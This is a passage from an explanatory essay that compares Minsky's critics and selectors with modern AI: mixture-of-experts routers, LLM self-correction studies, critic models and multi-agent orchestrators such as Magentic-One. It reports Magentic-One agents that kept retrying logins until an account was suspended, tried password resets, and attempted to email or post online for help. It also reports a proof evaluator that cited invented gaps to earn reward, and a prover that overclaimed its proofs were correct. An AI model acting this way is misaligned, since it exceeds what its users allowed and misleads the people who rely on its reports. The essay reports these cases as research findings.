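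Liu and Jing found that more options helped because a single option often settled on the first action that looked good in a state and never tried another. In a typical option, this had happened in about three-fifths of the states. Adding options reduced the chance that all of them would fail in the same state from 59 per cent to 4 per cent, although it did not improve any individual option. When Liu and Jing restored exploration inside the option, one option was enough to solve the task.

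Minsky's reason for having many methods was that each suits some problems better than others. Liu and Jing's experiments give a different reason, since the options were useful mainly as backups for one another. For comparison, if six options each failed independently in 59 per cent of states, all six would fail together in about 4 per cent (0.59⁶). A program can benefit from such backups without learning which method suits which problem. The result applies to option-critic, and other ways of learning options may not have the same fault.

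### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models contain another kind of learned selector. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, or piece of text, a gating network called the router scores every expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

For example, suppose a layer runs two experts at a time, and the highest scores are 2 and 1. The router turns these scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The first expert's output gets a weight of about 0.73 and the second's gets about 0.27. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and runs four per layer for each token.

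The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts for every token without diagnosing a problem, and it needs no record of a failed attempt. Each expert is only part of a layer and need not correspond to a method a person would recognise, such as planning or analogy. The purpose is to give a model more capacity without using all of it for every token. The approach dates from 1991 work by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, in which several networks learned to divide up a set of examples. This too looks like independent convergence on the selector in Minsky's scheme.

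In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) found that the set of active experts changed at 94 to 100 per cent of tokens in each of three mixture-of-experts models. This makes it hard to save memory by loading only some of the experts, since the model may use any of them for the next token.

Shen and Henderson applied option-critic to gpt-oss-20b. Each option is a set of 16 of the 32 experts in a layer. A small controller in each layer learns when to replace the set and which experts to load next, and the router chooses four experts from the current set. The reward depends on how closely the altered model's choice of words matches the original's, and each switch carries a penalty called a deliberation cost. They tested the model on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

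| Model | Correct answers | How often the set of 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 79.5% | 57.1% |
| Controller, cost 0.02 | 72.5% | 4.2% |
| Controller, cost 0.03 | 67.5% | 1.3% |
| Controller, cost 0.04 | 63.0% | 1.2% |

The original model has no controller, so its figure in the last column is how often the router would need an expert outside the last 16 loaded. When Shen and Henderson instead kept the 16 most frequently used experts permanently, accuracy was 55.5 per cent, so even rare switches were valuable. With sets of only eight experts and a cost of 0.02, accuracy fell to 48.5 per cent. The margins of error are about six or seven points, and each setting had only one training run.

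This is some evidence that a deliberation cost can prevent constant switching in a large model without destroying its abilities. Here it also reflects a real delay, because loading experts takes time. The controller learns when changing experts is worth that time, but it does not identify the type of problem. The design descends from option-critic, which builds on the options framework.

### LeCun's configurator

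Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gives a selector a much larger role in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper proposes a system of six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what may happen next, and an actor looks for good sequences of actions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a cost module measures the system's discomfort. The configurator, which acts as the selector, prepares the other modules for the task at hand. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this as "executive control", which the configurator might exercise by changing the other modules' parameters.

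The configurator is closer to Minsky's selector than a router is, because it can change how the whole system perceives, predicts and plans. If a household robot had to carry a full cup, for instance, the configurator could focus perception on the liquid and set a penalty for spills.

LeCun's "critic" is a value critic, a trainable part of the cost module that predicts future costs. The module also has a fixed part, for things like pain and hunger. The configurator would have to work out the cause of any trouble from other information.

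LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to divide a complex task into a sequence of subgoals. This is a serious gap because a list of settings would be enough only for a fixed set of tasks. For an unfamiliar task, the system must work out which settings it needs and in what order. LeCun starts from the question of how humans and animals learn so efficiently, and he relies on learned world models where Minsky relied on a large collection of critics. The configurator's resemblance to Minsky's selectors is therefore probably another case of independent convergence.

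### A switching controller inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) compare their controller with LeCun's configurator and claim progress on this open problem. A sequence model predicts the next item from those before it, as a language model does with text. Theirs predicted the actions of agents that moved around a small world.

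In one of these worlds, a grid of 49 squares, an agent had to step on coloured squares in a particular order. Each subgoal was a pair of colours to visit one after the other. The training recordings contained what agents had observed and done, but no rewards or descriptions of their goals. The model's internal activity still came to contain information about which subgoal an agent was pursuing.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the model, so that its settings could no longer change, and added a second network, called a metacontroller. It reads the model's internal activity about halfway through the layers and modifies it to steer the model towards a subgoal. At each step, a switch with a value between 0 and 1 determines how much of the present instruction to replace:

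new instruction = β × proposed instruction + (1 − β) × old instruction

The model continues with the same subgoal when β is near 0 and changes to another when β is near 1. The metacontroller was trained to improve the model's predictions of the recorded actions, with access to the whole recording, including what happened later. The switch learned to stay near 0 for long periods and jump to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoals, though nobody had marked those moments or penalised extra switches.

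In the final stage, a new policy with access only to the past learned, through reinforcement learning, which instruction to give whenever the switch called for one. The test task had twelve colours, twice as many as any training task, and the program received a reward only if it visited all of them in order. The original model, sampling its usual actions, completed such a task about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

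Choosing subgoals makes the search much smaller. The test task requires six subgoals in a row, each chosen from four, so there are only 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences. Choosing among four directions at each of forty steps would give 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴.

In 30 runs, the complete method typically reached a high success rate, while all the alternatives failed to learn within a million attempts. The same happened in a second world, where the program controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot. One alternative, which replaced the instruction at every step, succeeded fairly often at first but could not improve from there, so the benefit depended on keeping each instruction for a while. Another trained the model and the metacontroller together. For most settings, its switch then changed once at the start and never again, much as if a single option had taken over. Freezing the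 model prevented this.

The learned instructions were less reliable than the timing of the switches. In one test with the four-legged robot, an instruction to go to the blue square, inserted partway through a run, raised the success rate from 23 to 36 per cent. In another, an instruction to make a move between colours that never occurred in training raised it from 10 to 24 per cent. The instructions were sampled at random, and reinforcement learning could select better ones, but the results show that a well-timed switch does not guarantee the right behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and controlled, and that larger models need separate tests.

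The paper cites 73 works, none of them by Minsky, and its metacontroller has a different trigger from his metacritics. The metacontroller's switch learned where one subgoal ends and the next begins from nearly optimal recordings, in which agents rarely turned back. Minsky thought critics were most needed when an agent must recognise that its method has failed and change to another, but the recordings contained few examples of this.

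## Whether language models can criticise their own work

A language model can describe problems in words, so it might provide the diagnosis that a value critic's number leaves out. In the simplest design, a model drafts an answer, then repeatedly critiques and revises it.

The loop requires the model to detect that something is wrong, locate the fault, and repair it. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Similarly, a bookkeeper who adds a column twice and gets different totals has detected an error, but she still has to find the line it is on.

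*Self-Refine* (2023) uses separate prompts to have one model, without extra training, write a draft, give feedback on it, and write a new version that follows the feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition is met, relying only on its own judgement. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model's feedback on its own reply is that it contains no information about the game.

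In *Reflexion* (2023), an AI agent attempts a task and receives feedback from the environment, which may be only pass or fail. The agent then writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Because the environment detects the failure, the agent only has to locate and repair the fault. On household tasks in a simulated world, this method raised performance by 22 percentage points over twelve rounds.

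### The dispute over unaided correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their answers without the outside signal. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

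| Model and test | First answer | Loop stopped when right | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains in the third column may not reflect much insight. Each common-sense question has five options, and the loop continues only if the last answer was wrong. A model that guessed at random among the options it had not tried would correct half of its errors in two rounds. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, and its actual score was 89.7 per cent.

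Unaided revision can lower accuracy even if a model detects most of its errors, because the model may also change correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. It detects six of its ten errors and fixes three. It also wrongly flags nine correct answers and changes five of them to something wrong, so it ends with 88. The more accurate the model, the more correct answers it can spoil through false alarms. This fits Huang and colleagues' analysis, in which GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the arithmetic problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

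Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier claims of success. First, in one of Self-Refine's tests, the prompt for feedback described the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The second objection concerned the number of responses each method used. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's arithmetic reached 83.0 per cent with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2 per cent.

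### Which ability was missing

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Models were generally poor at finding a logical mistake in a chain of reasoning, even when it was unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks, so correcting mistakes was not the main obstacle at that time.

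Locating errors remained difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to identify the first error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate errors better when they write their reasoning as separate steps, because they can then give a step number instead of quoting the faulty words. The models in that study still tended to place the error later than stronger models did. This matters because a model that starts again from step six will keep a mistake it made in step three.

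A model can also look at the right sentence and still be unable to tell whether it contains an error. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), fifteen models read pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one set of notes, the evidence they cited overlapped with the erroneous sentence 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Their most common failure was to declare both notes wrong, and in most of those cases they had pointed to the right sentence in the faulty note.

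### What changed with reasoning models

The models in Huang and colleagues' experiment are now three years old. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often include checks, changes of direction and words such as "wait".

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't. He placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He then calculated a "blind spot":

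blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own ÷ success when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its correction rate falls when errors appear in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average across fourteen non-reasoning models was 64.5 per cent, while reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

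Tsui traces the difference to training data. Developers train ordinary models on example answers that almost never show someone noticing a mistake and going back. When he trained one ordinary model on 5,306 worked answers from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Artificial mistakes may be a poor substitute for these answers, since *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on them did not teach models to correct themselves.

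Adding the word "Wait" after the erroneous answer was an even simpler remedy, and it reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent without any training. The word doesn't identify the error, so it works rather like Minsky's B-brain when it interrupts a loop it cannot interpret. Like the B-brain, it may also disrupt work that was going well. Tsui tested only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would spoil a correct one.

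The size of the blind spot is also uncertain. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of ordinary models, which often recovered, sometimes without mentioning the error. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent, so they were able to catch at least that share of their errors. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

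Reasoning models don't use all their extra writing to correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them wrote after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The later passages made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

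These results are weaker evidence against self-criticism than they appear. Confirming a correct answer does no harm beyond the extra computation, and Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the model's first answer. If the model corrected a mistake before then, their figures would show only a correct first answer. Correcting mistakes early could be how reasoning models avoid Tsui's blind spot even though they rarely change an answer once they have one.

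### Societies of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, suggest that a reasoning model's written reasoning resembles a conversation among people who disagree. They collected the reasoning of two such models on 8,262 problems and had another model label it. DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions about 34 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, the most similar non-reasoning model, and changed perspective about 21 points more often. Both comparisons adjust for the greater length of R1's reasoning. In one chemistry problem, the labelling model identified five perspectives, including that of a sceptic who kept re-examining the assumptions.

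Models can develop these exchanges without anyone designing them. Kim and colleagues rewarded models only for accuracy and correct formatting during training, and the models began to question themselves.

To test whether conversation helps, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller reasoning model as it solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. When they strengthened a pattern of activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and the model checked its work more often. Weakening the pattern reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

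This is good evidence that the change improved the model's reasoning, at least on these puzzles, but weaker evidence that internal criticism was the reason. In Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis, habits such as checking, setting subgoals and working backwards accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. The "perspectives" are also labels that another model gave to parts of a single text, whereas Minsky's mental agents are separate processes, each too simple to hold a point of view. Kim and colleagues cite *The Society of Mind* in one sentence, as an earlier view of intelligence as interaction, and rely much more on research about human groups.

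### Tasks on which unaided revision works

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the unaided loop with newer models and had more success. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy every condition in a formula. Solutions are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average, and no model spoiled more than 2.1 per cent of its answers.

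Results on other tasks were mixed. On hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 per cent of its answers but changed 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. Across a broader collection of reasoning tasks, those with easier-to-check answers tended to benefit more. The researchers did not compare the loop with a majority vote, so they leave open Huang and colleagues' objection about the computation it uses.

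Long reasoning may help less when there is no agreed way to check an answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compared how well versions of the same models judged critiques of arguments with and without long reasoning. The differences were generally small, and long reasoning sometimes made the judgments worse.

### How a failed test supplies the diagnosis

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that copies of one model cannot give each other the evidence an outside source would supply, however long they discuss a problem. That must be true of facts the model lacks, but the SAT puzzles show that some errors have a different cause. The formula contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, and the models improved because they went back and checked.

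Outside tools help in both situations. Running a program can reveal behaviour that its author never considered. A proof checker, which applies fixed rules to every step of a formal proof, adds no new facts but checks the steps more reliably than a language model would. Good tools also raise few false alarms, so the model is less likely to change answers that were already right.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a function that should open a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. Suppose a model writes a function that checks whether the file's full path starts with the text "/safedir". When a user asks the model to review the function, it compares the check with the request and approves the function because the two seem to match.

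A tester now tries the path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt". The function should refuse, but it opens the file. The failure reveals the error and largely locates it, since only one line of the function decides whether to refuse. The input also suggests the cause, because "/safedir-old" is a different folder whose path begins with the same eight characters as "/safedir". The model can now infer that the function has to compare whole folder names.

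Next, the tester tries a link that is stored inside /safedir but leads to a file elsewhere, and the function opens that too. Comparing folder names does not help with links, so the model must also change the function to follow any link before checking the path. A model called CriticGPT flagged both similar names and links in its published critique of the original program. But the replacement it suggested, a standard function that compares folder names, would not by itself follow links.

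The tests were informative because somebody chose inputs that revealed the fault. A tester who tried only "/etc/passwords.txt" would have seen a correct refusal and missed it.

### Evaluators trained as separate models

Developers can also train one model to criticise another's output. William Saunders and colleagues developed an early version to help people assess answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that assessors who used a model's critiques found more flaws in about the same time. The largest increase was in minor flaws. The assessors edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they used, perhaps because the critiques were good, or because the assessors trusted them too readily.

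OpenAI's CriticGPT was a much larger attempt. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could do this fairly reliably because they knew what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

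CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also examined ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a person rechecked the answer, that person substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating in only 6 per cent of cases, but that comparison included answers in which CriticGPT might have found no problem.

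CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues name Saunders's work as their closest predecessor and do not cite Minsky, so they appear to have reached a similar idea independently of him.

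False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested a small coding model, which called 62 per cent of faulty programs faulty but also 29 per cent of correct ones. Half the programs were faulty, so about two-thirds of the alarms were right. If only ten in a hundred were faulty, the same model would raise about six true alarms and 26 false ones. Having it read each program twice and accepting every complaint would not solve this. If the two readings were independent, the model would catch 86 per cent of faulty programs but also flag 50 per cent of correct ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) therefore gives a false-alarm rate alongside every catch rate.

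OpenAI has described a newer code reviewer on its alignment blog. The company considers CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can search an entire codebase and run the code. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex missed fewer bugs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5. Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious faults or as many as it can find. Reporting more faults catches more bugs but raises more false alarms.

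### Correct scores with invented reasons

An evaluator can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to assess mathematical proofs. The model had to list a proof's faults and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score was to a mathematician's. If a proof deserved 0.5, the model could cite a gap that did not exist, give the proof 0.5 and still receive the full reward.

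They added a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the faults on the list are real and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. An invented gap could now reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores in them were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier also supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so some of this improvement may reflect what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly. Unlike one of Minsky's metacritics, it only judges what a critic has produced and does not choose which critics run.

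Shao and colleagues found that a proof-writing model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate evaluator could easily find flaws. They then also rewarded the model for assessing its own work honestly. The new model could usually tell its better proofs from its worse ones, and its accuracy improved over repeated revisions. With a great deal of computing time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert assessors. A model can therefore learn to criticise its own work, at least in a subject where experts agree about what counts as a fault.

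### How much of Minsky's critic these systems have

Self-Refine lacks the selector in Minsky's scheme, because the same step, revision, follows every critique. The model might recommend a completely different approach in its critique, but nothing in the loop ensures that it will take one.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) comes much closer. It trains a small model to monitor a larger AI agent as it repairs software. In one case, the agent kept trying to change a file with the same kind of editing command. The small model identified repeated steps and a poor choice of tool, and advised the agent to write out the new code as a block instead. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct repair. This advice contains a symptom, a suspected fault and a remedy, like the names Singh gave his critics in EM-ONE, but a model learned to produce it.

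A plausible sequence of events does not prove that the diagnosis was right, since the agent might have succeeded after any interruption. *CIVER* (2026) describes a way to test the diagnosis by making one change that repairs only the alleged defect and another unrelated to it. If the diagnosis is correct, a verifier's score should change a good deal after the repair and very little after the unrelated change. A verifier trained this way could tell defective code from its repaired version in 77 per cent of matched pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is useful, but the verifier still got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong.

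Some faults are also much easier to identify than others. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained an evaluator with the help of program tests. This left 34 per cent fewer failures from missing or misused software components than the best alternative method, but only 17 per cent fewer wrong results. One likely reason is that the error message for a missing component usually includes its name, whereas a wrong result can have almost any cause. The method also needs a test for every training task, and developers do not have tests for work such as writing documentation.

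## How multi-agent systems choose who does what

A system of several AI agents has to choose which one acts next, whereas a program that only drafts, criticises and revises never has to choose its next method. Some designers let a leading agent decide, and others put the decision to a vote. A router makes a similar choice before the work begins, when it picks the model that will handle a request.

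### Leaders and votes

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected language models to models that interpret images and had them question one another in English. They called a system with a leader a "monarchy" and a system that votes a "democracy".

One of their systems answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. A language model put a series of simpler questions to three image models and summarised the conversation, and a second language model, the leader, chose an answer from the summary. This monarchy answered 67.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60.3 per cent for the best single model. A democracy, in which the image models saw one another's answers and voted, did worse than the monarchy. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the image models understood language too poorly to help with the final decision.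 Democracy did better in another test, finding a particular moment in a long video from a written account of the video. The voters there were copies of ChatGPT that had each read a different part of the account, so they could probably follow one another's arguments better than the image models could.

Zhuge and colleagues name two inspirations: Minsky's society of mind and a 2015 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, that one neural network could learn to question another. The questioning comes from Schmidhuber's proposal, while Minsky contributes the more general idea that modules can achieve together what none could alone. The paper applies Minsky's idea so broadly that it counts Barto, Sutton and Anderson's cart-and-pole controller, which is three years older than *The Society of Mind*, as an early example.

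The paper's "critics" are evaluators. In one system, fifty of them, each told to respond as a member of some profession, voted on instructions for an image generator. The paper prominently credits Minsky, but its experiments do not use his critics and selectors, so it is best seen as a parallel to his work.

Zhuge and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, an "economy of minds" in which agents pay each other for services and disappear if they go bankrupt. The idea resembles the marketplace that Minsky mentioned as a way to settle conflicts between critics, but Zhuge and colleagues trace it to learning systems of the 1980s in which parts of a program paid the parts that had helped them earlier.

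### How Magentic-One plans and replans

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system with a much more detailed way of choosing which agent does what. An orchestrator directs four other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. All except ComputerTerminal use a language model.

One of the test questions asks which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The orchestrator begins by writing a "task ledger" of the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It might guess, for example, that Honolulu is the westernmost city. It then reads a description of each agent and writes a plan that assigns steps to the agents, who can depart from it.

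In every round after that, the orchestrator answers five questions:

- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The orchestrator also counts stalls, adding one whenever the team repeats itself or fails to make progress. When the count goes above two, the orchestrator stops and writes down what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently. It then updates its facts and guesses and makes a new plan, and all the agents clear their memories of the earlier conversation.

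Suppose WebSurfer has found a list of the presidents' birthplaces, but the map site it uses to locate those places starts requiring a password.

| Round | Repeating? | Progress? | Stalls | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | WebSurfer looks up the next city |
| 4 | No | No | 1 | WebSurfer reloads the site |
| 5 | Yes | No | 2 | WebSurfer tries another page of the same site |
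| 6 | Yes | No | 3 | The orchestrator makes a new plan |

The new plan might be to find a single table of city coordinates and have Coder write a program to compare them. Allowing two stalls gives the team a chance to recover from a small problem, such as a page that loads slowly, without abandoning its current plan.

This organisation helped on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and often several tools. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next agent, performance fell by 31 per cent. But the simpler version lacked a plan and explicit instructions as well as stall detection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from detecting stalls.

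### Comparing Magentic-One with Minsky's model

| Part of Magentic-One | Nearest part of Minsky's model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about repetition and progress | Critics | They detect a stall but not its type |
| Choice of the next agent | Selector | It happens every round, even when nothing is wrong |
| WebSurfer, Coder and the others | Ways to Think | Each is a set of tools, not a method of reasoning |
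| Written review after repeated stalls | Diagnostic critic | It comes after the decision to change the plan |
| Count of stalls | Metacritic | It leads to a new plan, but the five questions stay the same |

The questions about repetition and progress are close to what Minsky wanted from a B-brain. The orchestrator also has information that the B-brain of 1986 lacked, namely that the team needs the position of every city, so it can tell a useful series of similar searches from a useless one. However, it responds to every persistent stall by making a new plan, whether the cause is a password, a mistaken fact or a question with no answer. The written review may identify the cause, but the system has no equivalent of Minsky's selectors to match particular causes with particular remedies.

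The comparison is weakest for Ways to Think. WebSurfer could help the team find a similar problem that someone has already solved, check a fact, or contact an expert, which Minsky would assign to different methods. Fourney and colleagues considered dividing the work by role, with agents such as a planner, a researcher and a critic. They preferred to divide it by tool because a researcher and a data analyst might both need a browser, and a good browsing agent can serve many tasks. They compare this modularity to object-oriented programming, a way of organising software into reusable parts. They do not mention Minsky when they explain the design, so they seem to have reached a similar idea independently.

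The agents sometimes chose methods that nobody had intended. During development, a set-up error prevented them from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In a few other cases, they tried to get help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. Minsky's sample rules also end with asking someone for help, but a system that can choose this method also needs something like his suppressors to stop it from asking in ways its users would not allow.

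The system still repeated itself even though it checked for repetition every round. When Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the faults in the system's records, the most common was persisting with unproductive actions, such as repeating the same failed web search. The next most common was accepting a result without checking it enough.

### Routers and the cost of a stronger model

Designers of multi-agent systems must also choose a language model for each agent. In one version of Magentic-One, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, planned and wrote the code, while GPT-4o did the rest. The success rate on GAIA rose from 32.3 to 38.0 per cent, though each figure has a margin of error of more than five points.

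That assignment was fixed in advance. A router instead chooses a model for each request, typically sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger, more expensive model. It works like the router in a mixture of experts, except that it chooses between whole models, usually once per request.

The stronger model is worth using if the expected gain in quality is greater than the added cost:

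V × (p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

Here V is the value of a correct answer, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the cheap and strong models answer correctly, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends a similar comparison for deciding whether to add another agent to a team.

Suppose a company uses language models to answer customers' questions, and each correct answer saves it 50 cents of staff time. The cheap model costs 0.2 cents per question and the strong one costs 4 cents.

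| Question | Cheap model correct | Strong model correct | Expected gain | Added cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 96% | 98% | 1 cent | 3.8 cents | Cheap |
| Difficult | 55% | 85% | 15 cents | 3.8 cents | Strong |

If 800 of every thousand questions are routine, the company saves $437 after costs whether it uses only the cheap model or only the strong one, because the added value of the strong model's better answers equals their added cost. A perfect router would save $459.40.

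A real router has to estimate how difficult a question is before either model answers it, so it can make mistakes. The company loses 11.2 cents when the router sends a difficult question to the cheap model, but only 2.8 cents when it sends a routine question to the strong one. The router should therefore choose the strong model whenever the chance that a question is difficult is above 20 per cent (2.8 ÷ (2.8 + 11.2)), even though most questions near that threshold will be routine.

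A router of this kind selects without diagnosing a problem, like the router in a mixture of experts. A cascade is closer to Minsky's scheme because it switches models in response to a failure. It tries the cheap model first and passes the request to the strong one if an evaluator rejects the answer. The savings depend on how well the evaluator detects failures.

A system can also choose a whole team for each request. Guibin Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for a suitable arrangement of agents for each query and achieved comparable performance at 6 to 45 per cent of the cost (cited in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT).

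Kim and colleagues tested where in a team a stronger model is most useful, using a web research task and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With each company's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This suggests that choosing who does what was not the hardest part of that task. Teams with an orchestrator and a mixture of models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than similar teams made up entirely of the strong model.

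### How multi-agent systems fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. The systems wrote software, solved mathematics problems and carried out general tasks, with failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent. Six experts read 150 of the records closely, and the group used these to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure. When three experts applied the list independently, they agreed closely. The group then used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label the full collection.

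| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Actions that do not match the reasoning (13.2%); losing track of the task (7.4%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

The last category also includes stopping too early, which accounts for 6.2 per cent of the labelled failures. The rest of the category is weak checking, at 17.3 per cent. Repeating steps is the most common single failure, and it is the first thing Minsky suggested a B-brain might detect.

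Many of the checks were superficial. ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that did not work properly. It passed review because the code compiled, but nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked each program against the overall purpose of the task, ChatDev's success improved by 15.6 per cent.

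*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure in a forecasting system. In one case, the later agents in a chain did not check whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence, and the system produced a confident probability anyway. Winston's group had the same difficulty with a fixed chain of programs in the block-building robot. Adding critics can also do harm. In another case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view.

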